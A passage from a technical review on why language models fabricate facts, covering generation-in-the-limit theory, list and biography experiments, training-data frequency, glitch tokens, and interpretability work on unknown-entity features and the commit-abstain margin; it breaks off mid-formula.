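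A less demanding definition gives a much better result. Kleinberg and Wei put the target's strings in a fixed order, for example by importance, and ask what fraction of the first $n$ strings the generator ever outputs, as $n$ grows. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2026) cites their earlier proof that a generator can reach one half for every countable collection while making only finitely many errors. No generator can guarantee more than one half, because the adversary can reveal the other half first.

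In the example with cutoffs, a simple rule achieves this. Whenever the adversary reveals a multiple of four, the generator outputs the smallest multiple of four that neither side has used. Whenever the adversary reveals any other even number, the generator outputs the smallest unused even number that is not a multiple of four, which may be an error. If the target has a cutoff, the adversary has only finitely many such numbers to reveal, so the generator makes finitely many errors. If the target is all the even numbers, every output is correct and the generator produces about half of them. This is compatible with the impossibility proof, because the generator never has to commit to a complete set of possible outputs.

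A generator with overall coverage of one half can still leave large gaps, such as a whole topic or style. Kleinberg and Wei therefore also measure coverage within every sufficiently large local region. For some countable collections, no generator that eventually stops making errors can guarantee more than zero on this measure.

Neither definition of breadth fits real language models well. Softmax gives every token a positive probability, so a model that samples from its full distribution can produce any string. By Kalavasis and colleagues' definitions, such a model has complete breadth but is not consistent, even if its total probability of producing a false string is one in a billion. Unlike the singleton bound, their theorem concerns which strings a generator can produce, not how often it errs.

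### Whether tolerated errors buy breadth

If a generator must give up breadth to avoid all errors, one that is allowed some errors might cover more. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, study generators that make errors forever but at a limited rate, measured as the long-run fraction of steps at which the output is not a new valid string. For countable collections, a generator can reach a breadth of one half with only finitely many errors, so the new results are about uncountable collections, whose members cannot all be put in a numbered list.

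One of their collections arranges strings in groups on a branching tree. Each language contains every string in the groups along a single path from the root, and those groups have sizes 1, 2, 3 and so on. Once the adversary reveals one string from a group, the generator can safely output the rest of that group. But when the adversary has revealed the whole group, the generator has to guess which branch comes next, and the adversary can always take the other one. The generator therefore keeps making errors, one per group, but at a rate that falls towards zero because the groups keep growing. It makes 100 errors in the first 5,050 steps and 1,000 in the first 500,500.

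The main result is a strict hierarchy. For every error rate $\beta$ above zero and every breadth $\alpha$ from zero to one half, there is a collection for which some generator achieves exactly that error rate and breadth. No generator can achieve a lower error rate on that collection, however narrow its output, or greater breadth, however many errors it makes.

So in these collections, making more errors does not increase breadth at all. A simpler case shows how this can happen. Suppose the candidates are all sets of whole numbers that contain the powers of two. The powers of two are always correct outputs, but they are a vanishing fraction of the target if the adversary includes enough other numbers. If the generator tries any other number, the adversary can leave it out of the target, so the attempt only adds an error. Panigrahi and colleagues leave open whether a higher error rate increases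 breadth in any collection.

In *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation*, Ganju, McVoy and colleagues (2026) give a generator credit for a string only if it outputs the string by a deadline, which is later for strings further down the order. They prove that for some countable collections, a generator that eventually stops making errors can't guarantee any breadth above zero, whatever the deadlines. But a generator whose error rate shrinks towards zero can reach a breadth of one half if the deadlines grow faster than linearly with a string's position.

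The example with cutoffs shows why if we replace the multiples of four with powers of two. The adversary can reveal only powers of two for a very long time. A generator that avoids any risk of error outputs only powers of two and misses the deadlines for 6, 10, 12 and most other even numbers. If it occasionally guesses such numbers, they count as correct when the target is the even numbers, and otherwise they are errors that become rarer over time. The generator does gain breadth by accepting errors, but this trade-off comes from the deadlines. It doesn't imply that real models must trade accuracy for variety, which has to be tested with experiments on decoding.

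### What invalid examples add

The conflict between validity and breadth disappears if the generator also receives invalid strings, labelled as such. Suppose the adversary goes through every possible string and says whether it belongs to the target. Gold showed that identification then becomes possible for every countable collection. Going down the list of candidates now works, because any wrong candidate differs from the target on at least one string, and the label on that string rules it out. Kalavasis and colleagues use this result to construct a generator that achieves both validity and breadth.

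In the number example, the label "6 is invalid" establishes that the target is the multiples of four. Valid examples alone could never do that, because every multiple of four is also even.

*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) finds the same pattern for checking a model's output. Its detector receives valid strings, can check whether the model is able to produce any given string, and has to decide whether everything the model can produce is valid. The paper proves that this is possible from valid examples alone for exactly those collections that are identifiable in the limit, and for every countable collection if the detector also receives examples labelled as invalid.

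Seeing valid strings alongside invalid ones may not be enough without labels. *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (2026) considers unlabeled pairs in which exactly one string is valid. If the target is either the odd numbers or the even numbers, every pair contains one odd and one even number, so no number of pairs can reveal which set is the target.

Both Kalavasis and colleagues and Karbasi and colleagues see these results as theoretical support for training models on human feedback. The support is fairly weak, because the proofs assume that every string eventually gets a correct label, while human raters judge a tiny sample of outputs and make mistakes. A negative example also carries little information about an arbitrary fact. Learning that Kalai's birthday is not 3 July leaves hundreds of other dates and gives no information about anyone else's birthday. The proofs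 do establish that negative examples can show which strings fall outside a language, something valid examples alone often can't do. They don't establish whether a particular kind of fine-tuning supplies enough of this information.

### From the model to real prompts

The guarantees for generation rest on assumptions that no real model meets. They assume that the generator has a list that is certain to include the truth, that its examples contain no errors, and that it has unlimited time and computing power. They also treat each string as either valid or invalid, with no probability that a claim is true.

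The results that assume an adversary are worst-case, and no adversary chooses real text. Kalavasis and colleagues reduce this problem by proving their impossibility result for random samples. They also show that with random samples, the probability that a suitable generator's support includes any invalid or already seen string can fall exponentially as the sample grows. But the rate depends on the unknown distribution, so we can't use this result to calculate how much data a given target needs.

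The positive theorem requires a countable collection of candidates, which excludes more than it appears to. Suppose each person on an endless list has an arbitrary birthday, and the valid strings are the correct pairs of person and date. There are uncountably many ways to assign the dates, so the theorem doesn't apply. Whenever the generator outputs a birthday for someone new, the adversary can choose a different date and so prevent the generator from ever producing a new valid string. In this theory, a generator can produce new text without errors when the candidates share enough structure for examples to provide information about unseen strings, but Kalai and Vempala's arbitrary factoids lack that structure.

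The basic model also has no prompts, so the generator can restrict itself to safe strings. Kleinberg and Mullainathan add prompts in an extension, where the adversary supplies a prompt at each step and the generator must output a new valid string that begins with it. Generation in the limit remains possible if every candidate language contains arbitrarily long continuations of every prompt. This holds even for prompts that never appear in the examples.

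But with prompts, no fixed number of examples is enough, even for two candidates. Suppose that strings consist of the letters a and b, and that both candidates contain every string that begins with a. Among strings that begin with b, one candidate contains those of odd length and the other those of even length. Without prompts, the generator could avoid errors by continuing to output strings that begin with a. But if the adversary reveals a million strings that begin with a and then gives the prompt "b", the generator has no evidence about which lengths are valid. Under this model, it can't abstain, so it has to guess.

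## Experiments that ask models for more than they know

Researchers can ask a language model to list more items than exist. *From Loops to Oops* (Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues, 2024) used prompts such as "The following 25 colors are in the Olympic rings", although the rings have only five.

### Lists with too few true answers

The main dataset has 95 questions, each with no more than 15 correct answers (the appendix gives the limit as 10). The answers are short and common on the web, so even a weak model should produce some of them. Every prompt asks for 25 answers, so a model that fills the list has to make some up or repeat itself.

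Ivgi and colleagues gave the prompts to four families of open models (Pythia, OLMo, Llama 2 and Llama 3), mostly with greedy decoding. A program labelled each item as correct, fabricated or repeated, and its processing was right in over 95% of the cases checked by hand. A wrong item counts as fabricated the first time it appears and as repeated after that.

Asked for 25 planets in the solar system, one model listed the eight real ones, then Pluto, Ceres, Pallas, Vesta and Juno. It filled the remaining twelve places by cycling through the last four. Astronomers once counted all five as planets, so the false items aren't random.

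Nearly all the lists begin with correct items, continue with fabricated ones, and end with repetitions. In longer free text, the model also produces degenerate text, restating earlier claims in slightly different words before repeating them exactly. For example, Llama 3 8B began a biography of the actress Elsa Pataky with her real films. It then made up parents and two brothers for her, went through her film credits again one at a time, and finally repeated the same text in a loop.

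Ivgi and colleagues compared the order of the labels with random shufflings of the same labels, and got p-values below $10^{-8}$ for every model and dataset. These p-values somewhat overstate the evidence, because an item can't be a repetition until it has appeared once, so repetitions would tend to come late anyway. But the labelling doesn't force correct items to come before fabricated ones. A model could write Pluto first and Mercury tenth, though such orderings are rare. This is fairly good evidence that, at least for lists, models start fabricating where recall fails.

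The eight Pythia models range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters and had the same training data, which makes them useful for studying the effect of size. Larger models gave more correct items, more fabricated items and fewer repetitions. Longer pretraining had the same effect. Early in training, after 2 to 4 billion tokens, the 6.9-billion-parameter model mostly repeated itself.

Instruction tuning (fine-tuning on examples of following instructions) also generally replaced repetitions with fabrications. The instruction-tuned Llama 3 70B was an exception. It often stopped early or changed the subject, so it gave fewer items of every kind, but a similar share of them were fabricated.

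Ivgi and colleagues found the same pattern when they removed the number 25 from the prompt. As the Pythia models got larger, repetitions per list fell from 16.4 to 9.7, and fabricated items rose from 2.9 to 6.2. Larger models have fewer gaps in their knowledge, but where gaps remain, they produce errors that are harder to spot than repetition.

Ivgi and colleagues also searched the fabricated text for passages that the models had copied word for word from public text, and found none longer than a few tokens.

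### Invented artists and obscure lives

Ivgi and colleagues replaced the subjects of 100 real list questions with plausible names of people who don't exist, so that the questions had no correct answers. A question about the manga artist Ryoichi Ikegami became "The following 25 manga were drawn by Haru Tanemura". Pythia models never abstained on these questions. The share of fabricated answers rose from about 15% in models with fewer than a billion parameters to over 30% in larger ones, while the share of repetitions fell.

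The small models' fabrications were less varied and less convincing, but that doesn't mean the small models were more honest. Tanemura drew nothing, so every title in the list is unsupported, including the repeated ones. If the percentages are shares of the 25 requested items, a small model made up about four titles and kept repeating them, while a large one made up about eight.

The prompt also includes the statement that Tanemura drew 25 manga. A base model continues documents, and almost any real document with this opening would go on to list the titles. A list of titles is therefore a reasonable prediction, even though the titles it gives are fabricated.

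(A made-up name might still occur somewhere in the training data. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes checks on invented place names against a geographical database and the web, and warns that even these can't guarantee absence from an undisclosed corpus.)

The biographies are closer to ordinary use. Ivgi and colleagues sampled 25 people from each of five levels of popularity and asked Pythia models to write about them. ChatGPT 3.5 then checked each claim against Wikipedia. For the rarest people, larger models made more claims and more false ones. But the study that introduced this checking method had found that larger models within a family were generally more precise. The biographies are therefore weaker evidence about the effect of model size than the lists, where the correct answers are fixed in advance.

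### Random sampling and prompts that show how to stop

Greedy decoding is known to cause loops, so it might explain some of the repetition. Ivgi and colleagues therefore sampled five lists per question from Pythia-12B at each of several temperatures. Higher temperatures reduced repetition but increased fabrication and lowered the number of correct items.

They suggest that correct items are lost because sampling sometimes passes over the most likely token. If the first token of a true answer has probability 0.51, greedy decoding always picks it, but sampling at temperature 1 misses it 49% of the time. Top-p sampling, which draws only from the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total $p$, gave the same pattern as $p$ increased. The effect of temperature on these lists is weak evidence about its effect on stories, where a less likely token can be just as good.

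Next, Ivgi and colleagues tried to get the models to stop. For base models, they put three short lists before the question, such as the two moons of Mars, each ending when the true answers ran out. This was a few-shot demonstration of abstaining. Pythia and OLMo models stopped only slightly more often and still produced over seven fabricated items per list on average. Llama 2 and Llama 3 models did much better, leaving up to 20 of the 25 places empty on average by moving on to a new list. (Pythia-410M seemed to be good at stopping too, but it was mostly writing a list of about five items and then repeating the whole list, question included.)

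For instruction-tuned models, the researchers instead added an instruction to give only facts the model was sure of and then stop. Nearly all of these models fabricated more with the instruction than without it.

Ivgi and colleagues conclude that such behaviours are unavoidable under uncertainty in current pretrained models. This is too strong, given that three examples of stopping were enough to make the Llama base models stop often. A better reading is that base models fabricate by default, but some can stop when shown examples of stopping.

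The newest models in the study date from 2024, and many of the tests used base models that had no natural way to end a list, so we can't infer from the results how often current assistants fabricate. Commercial assistants may also be trained against fabrication or have extra checks around the model, and the experiments tested neither.

### Synthetic biographies

The list experiments infer what a model lacks from what it fails to produce. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) avoided this inference by writing the entire training set. They generated 64,000 people, each with a random birthdate, birthplace, university, degree subject, employer and city of residence, and trained a model of 44 million parameters on their short biographies. No fact about a person could be worked out from another fact. They kept another 16,000 people out of training.

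The model learned in three phases. At first it learned only which values were common, for example what share of people came from Shanghai. Its performance then stayed flat for a long time, and for longer when there were more people to learn. Finally, it began to learn which facts belonged to which person. Each test paired a person with a sentence template the model had not seen used for them, so it couldn't succeed by reciting a memorised sentence.

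For a person outside the training data, the best possible prediction is just the distribution of values in the population. If $p$ is that distribution and $q$ is the model's prediction for the person's name, the expected loss is

$$H(p)+\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$$

Here $H(p)$, the entropy of $p$, is the loss of an ideal model with no information about individuals. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if $q=p$ and positive otherwise. Zucchet and colleagues define hallucination as a loss above $H(p)$ on unseen people, which means the model is overconfident about them.

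Suppose there are 100 equally common birthplaces. A model that gives each a 1% probability has an expected loss of $\ln 100\approx4.61$. If it gives 50% to one arbitrary birthplace and divides the rest evenly among the others, its expected loss rises to about 5.24.

The loss on unseen people rose above $H(p)$ shortly after the plateau, as the model learned about the people in its training data. So learning facts about some people made the model overconfident about people it had not seen. Nothing in the training data discouraged this, because every name belonged to someone the model could learn about.

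A model can fabricate without being overconfident by this definition. During the plateau, the model already had to complete "is a native of" with some city, and the city would usually have been wrong. A reader who saw only one output couldn't tell whether the model had given that city a probability of 1% or 50%, but someone who sampled several answers could, because a model that gave it 1% would keep changing its answer.

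Even after the plateau, the model was less confident about unseen people than about people it had seen, so its probabilities contained some information about which answers lacked support. Zucchet and colleagues call this part of their work preliminary. The biographies also contained no statements that a fact was unknown, so the model had no chance to learn to abstain.

In another run, 8,000 of the 128,000 people were "celebrities", with eight times the weight of the others in the training data. The model predicted the celebrities' facts confidently and correctly, but was right only about 50% of the time for everyone else. The facts were equally arbitrary for both groups, so the difference must come from how often the facts appeared in training.

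### How often a fact appears in real training data

Real training data is even less balanced. *LMEnt* (2025) presents a pretraining corpus with annotated mentions of 7.3 million entities. Only about 13,000 of them have more than a thousand incoming hyperlinks, while almost a million have exactly one.

Kandpal and colleagues found that models' accuracy rises with the number of relevant documents in the training corpus. They also tested whether questions about rare facts are simply harder, by having people answer the questions with the relevant text in front of them. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, where the models did worst. When the researchers removed about 30% of the corpus and retrained a model, accuracy on questions about rare facts hardly changed, because the original model had already got most of them wrong.

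They also estimated that a model would need around a quadrillion parameters to be competitive on rare facts. The estimate extends a trend line fitted to one model family, BLOOM, by several orders of magnitude and assumes the training data stays the same. It is more reliable as evidence that increasing size alone was an inefficient remedy than as a prediction of what later models would need.

*When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) similarly found that almost all the benefit of model size was on questions about popular subjects. It used PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions with Wikipedia page views as a proxy for training data coverage. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, models with 6 and 20 billion parameters scored 15% and 16%, and a version of the much larger GPT-3 scored 19%.

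When a type of question in PopQA had few possible answers, models' wrong answers tended to be the most common one, such as red for questions about colour. This resembles the first phase in the synthetic biographies, when the model had learned which values were common but not who they belonged to. Models did well on questions about countries even for obscure subjects, probably because names contain clues. Some correct answers about rare subjects are therefore lucky or educated guesses, so accuracy can overstate what a model has learned.

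More recent results are somewhat better for large models. Ye and colleagues wrote questions about entities in OLMo 2's training corpus, and the table groups the scores by how often the entity appears there. Each question has four options, so random guessing would score 25%.

| OLMo 2 model | Frequent entities | Entities that appear once | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 86.5% | 53.6% | 32.9 |
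| 13 billion parameters | 87.7% | 60.9% | 26.8 |
| 32 billion parameters | 92.2% | 68.2% | 24.0 |

Here, model size helped more with rare entities than with frequent ones. The difference from PopQA may be partly due to the format, because recognising an answer among four options is easier than producing it. The counts also include only exact name matches, so some entities may have appeared more than once under other names.

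Five worked examples in the prompt raised the smallest model's score on the rare entities from 53.6% to 63.3%, but made no real difference for the largest. On questions about later events, the examples raised the smallest model's score by only two to four points. So worked examples can help a model use facts it has seen, but they do little to replace missing ones.

Ye and colleagues also asked the models whether their own answers were correct. The largest model judged this correctly about 84% of the time on academic questions from its training data and about 54% on unseen events. But it had answered 83% of the academic questions correctly, so it would have scored 83% by approving every answer. Approving every answer would have scored only about 44% on unseen events, so the model beat that strategy by more on the unseen events than on the academic questions. The figures therefore don't establish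 the collapse of self-knowledge that Ye and colleagues infer from the drop. They acknowledge that they didn't adjust for how many answers were right.

### Glitch tokens

A token itself can be unfamiliar to a model. Developers usually build a model's vocabulary from a separate, smaller body of text before training. A string that is common in that text but rare in the training data gets its own token, called a glitch token, which the model hardly learns how to use.

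In *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, Cooper and Watkins reported a set of glitch tokens in GPT-2 and GPT-3. Many made GPT-3 give varying outputs at temperature zero, where the output should always be the same. According to *GlitchMiner* (2024), glitch tokens can make models produce repetitive, nonsensical or completely unrelated text.

Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, developed a way to find these tokens from a model's weights. Each token has a learned vector, and in many models the vectors of rarely seen tokens stay close to zero. Land and Bartolo then prompted the model to repeat each suspected token, and confirmed the token as a glitch if the model gave it a probability below 1%. For OLMo, whose training data is public, the measures taken from the weights closely tracked how often each token appeared in training.

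They typically confirmed between 0.1% and 1% of a vocabulary as glitch tokens. GPT-NeoX 20B, whose vocabulary came from the same dataset as its training text, had 10 confirmed tokens. OLMo 7B reused that vocabulary with different training data and had 178. This supports the explanation that glitch tokens come from a mismatch between the text used to build the vocabulary and the text used to train the model.

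*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of fabrication from a glitch token. A model correctly described "fort awesome" as an icon library, but described "fortawesome", without the space, as a game about building forts. The second answer was fluent and specific, and its subject seems to have come from the letters of the name.

Tang and colleagues cite reports of glitch tokens in models as recent as GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. They found much higher rates than Land and Bartolo did, with glitch tokens making up 17% of the vocabulary of Llama 3.1 8B and 12% of that of Qwen3.8-27B. But they count a token as a glitch if the model fails to repeat it, spell it or count its characters. Models often fail at spelling and counting for other reasons, so most of these tokens probably don't lead to made-up descriptions.

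Their repair is better evidence about the cause. They replaced each glitch token with other tokens that spell the same string, leaving the text and the model's weights unchanged. This fixed 85% of glitch tokens on average across ten models, and "fortawesome" was again correctly identified as an icon library. In that case, the model had learned the relevant fact and failed only because the name was tokenized in an unfamiliar way. However, the 85% figure covers repeating, spelling and counting, so the evidence that the repair also stops fabrication is mostly this one example.

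## Measurements inside models facing unfamiliar inputs

In the experiments with lists, biographies and trivia, the researchers judged a model by what it wrote. Researchers who have a model's weights can also record its internal activity while it reads a prompt, and check whether that activity differs between familiar and unfamiliar inputs before the model starts to answer. If it does, they still need to explain why the model answers anyway.

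### How sparse autoencoders work

A language model processes text in layers. Each token has a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and the components of each layer add to it. Attention heads copy information between the vectors of different tokens, while multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) transform each vector separately. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's vector to compute scores for the next token.

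The individual numbers in these vectors rarely have a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network that rewrites a vector as a sum of a few *features*, many of which people can interpret. It approximates the vector $x$ by

$$\hat x=b+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the fixed direction of feature $i$, $f_i(x)\ge 0$ is how active that feature is, and $b$ is a constant vector. Training minimises

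$$\|x-\hat x\|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(x)$$

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The second penalises the total strength of the active features, so most features are zero for any given token, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. Some versions penalise the number of active features instead. Researchers then work out what a feature represents by looking at the inputs that activate it most.

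### More active features on scrambled text

In *From Noise to Narrative*, Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025) trained an autoencoder on ordinary web text for each of the twelve layers of Pythia-160m, a small open model. They then shuffled chunks of text and counted the active features. Shuffling affected the count most at the ninth layer, where the autoencoder had 24,576 features.

| Text | Average number of active features at layer 9 |
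|---|---|
| Original order | 67.6 |
| Shuffled in chunks of 30 words | 71.4 |
| Shuffled in chunks of 10 words | 80.2 |
| Shuffled in chunks of 6 words | 91.5 |
| Shuffled in pairs of words | 130.4 |
| Shuffled word by word | 149.0 |

Shuffling single words therefore added 81 features, more than doubling the count. In the first three layers the count changed by less than one.

Scrambling text increases the number of features it activates, even though scrambled text contains less meaning. Suresh and colleagues attribute the increase to the model imposing familiar concepts on input that doesn't justify them, and they argue that this leads to hallucination.

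To support this, they gave an image model 1.3 million pictures of random noise, trained autoencoders on the resulting activity, and only then tested the learned features on real photographs. Many features responded to one recognisable kind of thing, such as bookshelves or snowy scenes. Adding a feature's direction to the activity for an unrelated photograph sometimes made the model label the photograph as that feature's subject. So noise seems to activate directions that the model also uses to classify real images.

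The higher counts on text have a simpler explanation, though. The autoencoders learned to describe activity from ordinary text with few features. Scrambled text produces unusual activity, and an autoencoder may need more features to approximate it, much as a person needs more words to describe an object that has no name. The count would then rise even if the model were not applying unjustified concepts. Suresh and colleagues partly adopt this reading in their 2026 follow-up, which treats the count as a sign of how long a description an input needs. The count may still be a useful measure of unfamiliarity, even if the extra features don't lead to fabricated text.

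The typo experiments in the follow-up had better control over what was unfamiliar, because the toy model had trained only on stories without typos. The model also read text one character at a time, which avoided the problem with "fortawesome" because a typo couldn't change how the text was split into tokens. The number of distinct active features at the sixth of the model's eight layers rose almost linearly with the share of misspelt words, and was nearly 30% higher with a typo in every word than on clean text.

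The typos that lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on MMLU also increased its number of active features. The researchers couldn't observe GPT-4o mini's internal activity, but its accuracy on MMLU fell from 82.1% to 74.9% when 5% of words had typos. The drop was similar but somewhat smaller on a version of MMLU designed to exclude questions that models might have memorised.

Typos could raise the feature count and lower accuracy independently, so these results don't establish that the extra features cause the errors. MMLU also doesn't measure fabrication, so the evidence that the features cause it comes from a separate experiment on summaries.

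### Predicting and suppressing unfaithful summaries

In a 2025 study, Suresh and colleagues used Gemma 2B, a small Google model fine-tuned to follow instructions, to summarise 1,006 articles. A separate program scored each summary from 0 (faithful to its article) to 1 (unfaithful). The researchers then fitted a linear model to predict the score from the features active while Gemma processed the prompt, before it generated any text.

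Features from layer 11 of 18 gave the best predictions. On articles left out of the fitting, they explained about 27% of the variation in scores ($R^2=0.271$). They also correctly predicted whether a score would be above or below the median 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Features from the last layer predicted the scores no better than chance. So Gemma's activity while reading an article can be used to predict moderately well whether its summary will be unfaithful.

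But this experiment doesn't test the proposal that disordered input activates extra features, which then lead to fabrication. The articles were in their normal order, and the prediction used which features were active and how strongly, not how many were active. Some features may simply identify kinds of articles that are hard to summarise.

The score also measures faithfulness to the article rather than truth, and it can penalise summaries that invent nothing. For an article about a schoolboy with a rare blood cancer, Gemma wrote only that his story is a reminder to stay positive in adversity. This summary scored badly, although its main fault was vagueness. Another summary was a clear fabrication that described Thomas Tuchel, a football manager the article never mentioned, as a midfielder.

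Next, Suresh and colleagues took the ten features that mattered most to the prediction, out of 16,384, and set them to zero while Gemma read each article. On the 252 articles with the worst original summaries, the mean score fell from 0.91 to 0.72.

This comparison is much weaker than it looks because they don't report a control in which they suppressed ten random features. They selected these 252 summaries for their bad scores, and some would have been unusually bad by chance, so any change to the model that altered its wording would probably improve the average. They also don't report a test on articles that weren't used to choose the ten features. The ranking squares each feature's weight, so it measures how much a feature matters to the prediction, not whether it raises or lowers the score. The result is compatible with these features causing fabrication, but establishing that would require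 a random-feature control.

Suresh and colleagues also used features to predict errors on question-answering benchmarks, which is closer to the problem of missing facts. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen error gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct answer (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). On the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, layer 11 features reached 0.708 and the best rival method reached 0.689, a difference smaller than the variation between test runs. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions, features reached only 0.539, compared with 0.664 for the best rival. Features of the prompt therefore contain some information about coming errors, but how much depends heavily on the task.

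### Features for known and unknown names

Counting features treats them all alike. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) instead looked for particular features that distinguish names a model can recall facts about from names it can't.

They asked Google's Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classified an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. For each feature, they computed

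$$s=\text{share of known names that activate it}-\text{share of unknown names that activate it}$$

measured at the last token of the name. A feature that detects known names has $s$ close to 1, and one that detects unknown names has $s$ close to −1. They then chose the features that worked best across all four kinds of entity, by ranking each feature on the kind where it did worst.

The features that best separated known from unknown entities were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, the known-entity feature responded to LeBron James, San Francisco and *12 Angry Men*. The unknown-entity feature responded to an invented player, Wilson Brown, and to altered versions of famous names, such as "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine" as a Beatles song. This feature can therefore respond to unfamiliar combinations of common words. Ferrando and colleagues also tested the features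 on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The unknown-entity features were active more often on these titles, and the known-entity features less often.

These autoencoders were trained on the base models, so the signal for an unfamiliar name exists before fine-tuning teaches a model to refuse. This is consistent with Zucchet and colleagues' experiments on synthetic biographies, where a model trained without examples of abstention was still less confident about people outside its training data.

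To test whether the features affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues steered the fine-tuned version of each model. Steering means adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the model's activity:

$$x\leftarrow x+\alpha\,d_i$$

They used 100 questions about unknown entities, some of which Gemma 2 2B already declined to answer. Boosting the unknown-entity feature made it decline almost all of them. When they changed the model's weights so that no component could write in that feature's direction, refusals fell sharply. Boosting the known-entity feature reduced refusals only slightly, although in one example it made the model invent details about Wilson Brown. Unlike Suresh and colleagues, they compared their results with steering along ten random features at the same strength.

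The interventions added a vector about twice the size of the original activity, so a model might behave differently under them than in ordinary use. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, so it isn't clear how much control these features have in larger models.

Recognising a name also affects how the model retrieves facts. In Gemma 2, certain attention heads in later layers carry facts from the name to the end of the prompt, where the answer begins. These heads attended more to known names than to unknown ones. Boosting the unknown-entity feature reduced that attention even for known names, and boosting the known-entity feature increased it. The unknown-entity feature may therefore cause refusals partly by blocking recall.

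Ferrando and colleagues also asked Gemma whether it was sure it knew an entity. Gemma leaned towards "yes" even for unknown entities, and boosting the known-entity feature increased this tendency only slightly. A model's statements about what it knows can therefore be less accurate than its internal features.

### The default refusal and half-familiar names

Researchers at Anthropic studied how recognition affects refusal in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used attribution graphs, diagrams that show how active features strengthen or weaken one another on a particular prompt. When the model was given a document to continue that ended with "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it named pickleball. Asked in a chat which sport Batkin plays, it replied that it couldn't find a record of him.

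In the chat, the conversation format alone activated a group of "can't answer" features. The model therefore refuses by default and answers only when something suppresses these features. Unknown-name features strengthened the refusal for Batkin. For the basketball player Michael Jordan, features specific to him activated known-entity and known-answer features, which suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model answered "Basketball".

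The researchers tested this explanation by changing the features. When they boosted the known-answer features on the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed the same features on the question about Jordan, the model sometimes produced words that suggested uncertainty. But boosting the unknown-name features wasn't enough to make it refuse to answer the question about Jordan.

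That last result is the reverse of what Ferrando and colleagues found in Gemma 2 2B, where the unknown-entity feature had a strong effect and the known-entity feature a weak one. In both models, some signal of familiarity affects whether the model answers. The interventions on Claude had to be strong compared with the features' normal activity, which suggests that the graphs captured only part of the mechanism.

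A model's default refusal should protect against fabrication, but a familiar name can switch it off even when the model lacks the fact. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he didn't write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, Claude declined to answer.

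Some of the known-entity and known-answer features that were active for Jordan were also active for Karpathy, though more weakly. When the researchers suppressed these features enough, the "can't answer" features became more active and Claude eventually refused to answer. So Claude seems to have answered because Karpathy's name activated the known-entity and known-answer features, and then to have produced the most plausible guess it could.

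This is one example, and the researchers chose it because the model got it wrong. If the mechanism is common, though, models would be more likely to fabricate details about a half-familiar name than about a completely unknown one. A model might decline to write the Scottish lighthouse keeper's biography if her name never appeared in its training data, but invent a birthplace and a career if her name had appeared in a list of keepers.

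A model can also recognize an entity and still get a fact about it wrong. The Effective Altruism Forum post *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b* reports that the model confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when prompted in Arabic.

### A margin between answering and abstaining

The features for names don't measure how close a model comes to abstaining. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, do this with the scores for the first token of the answer. They made a list $\mathcal A$ of 17 tokens that typically begin an abstention, such as "Sorry", "Unknown" and the "I" of "I don't know". All other tokens form the set $\mathcal C$. If $z_t(x)$ is the model's score for token $t$ after prompt $x$, the margin is

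$$\Delta(x)=\max_{t\in\mathcal C}z_t(x)-\max_{t\in\mathcal A}z_t(x)$$

A positive margin means the model leans towards answering. For one unanswerable question, the small model Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of 3.25, so at temperature 1 its best answering token was about 26 times as likely as its best abstaining token (by the softmax formula, $e^{3.25}\approx26$).

The sign of the first-token margin matched what the models did in their full responses in 97.6% of cases, even though a model can begin an answer and then abandon it.

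Nguyen and colleagues computed margins for ten fine-tuned models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions from three benchmarks. The mean AUROC was 0.811, so an answerable question had a higher margin than an unanswerable one about 81% of the time. But 27% of unanswerable questions had a margin of zero or more, meaning the model leaned towards answering. The table gives averages over the ten models.

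| Benchmark | Why some questions are unanswerable | AUROC | Unanswerable questions that tip towards an answer | Answerable questions that tip towards abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KUQ | The problem is unsolved or the event is in the future | 0.79 | 33% | 24% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | The supplied passage doesn't contain the answer | 0.79 | 39% | 22% |
| MuSiQue | One of the documents needed is missing | 0.86 | 10% | 42% |

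The last column matters because a model can avoid unsupported answers by abstaining more often. Qwen 3.5 9B tipped towards an answer on only 11% of unanswerable questions, the lowest share of any model, but it tipped towards abstention on 45% of answerable ones.

None of these benchmarks isolates the effect of thin coverage in training data. Unsolved problems have no known answer for a model to learn, and answering a question about a supplied passage depends mostly on reading the passage carefully. A question about Kalai's birthday would count as answerable, because it has a correct answer. Nguyen and colleagues exclude wrong answers to answerable questions from their scope, so their results apply to obscure facts only by analogy.

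### The commit-abstain circuit

Every attention head and MLP adds something to the final vector, so the margin is approximately a sum of their contributions:

$$\Delta(x)=\kappa(x)+\sum_k v_k(x)$$

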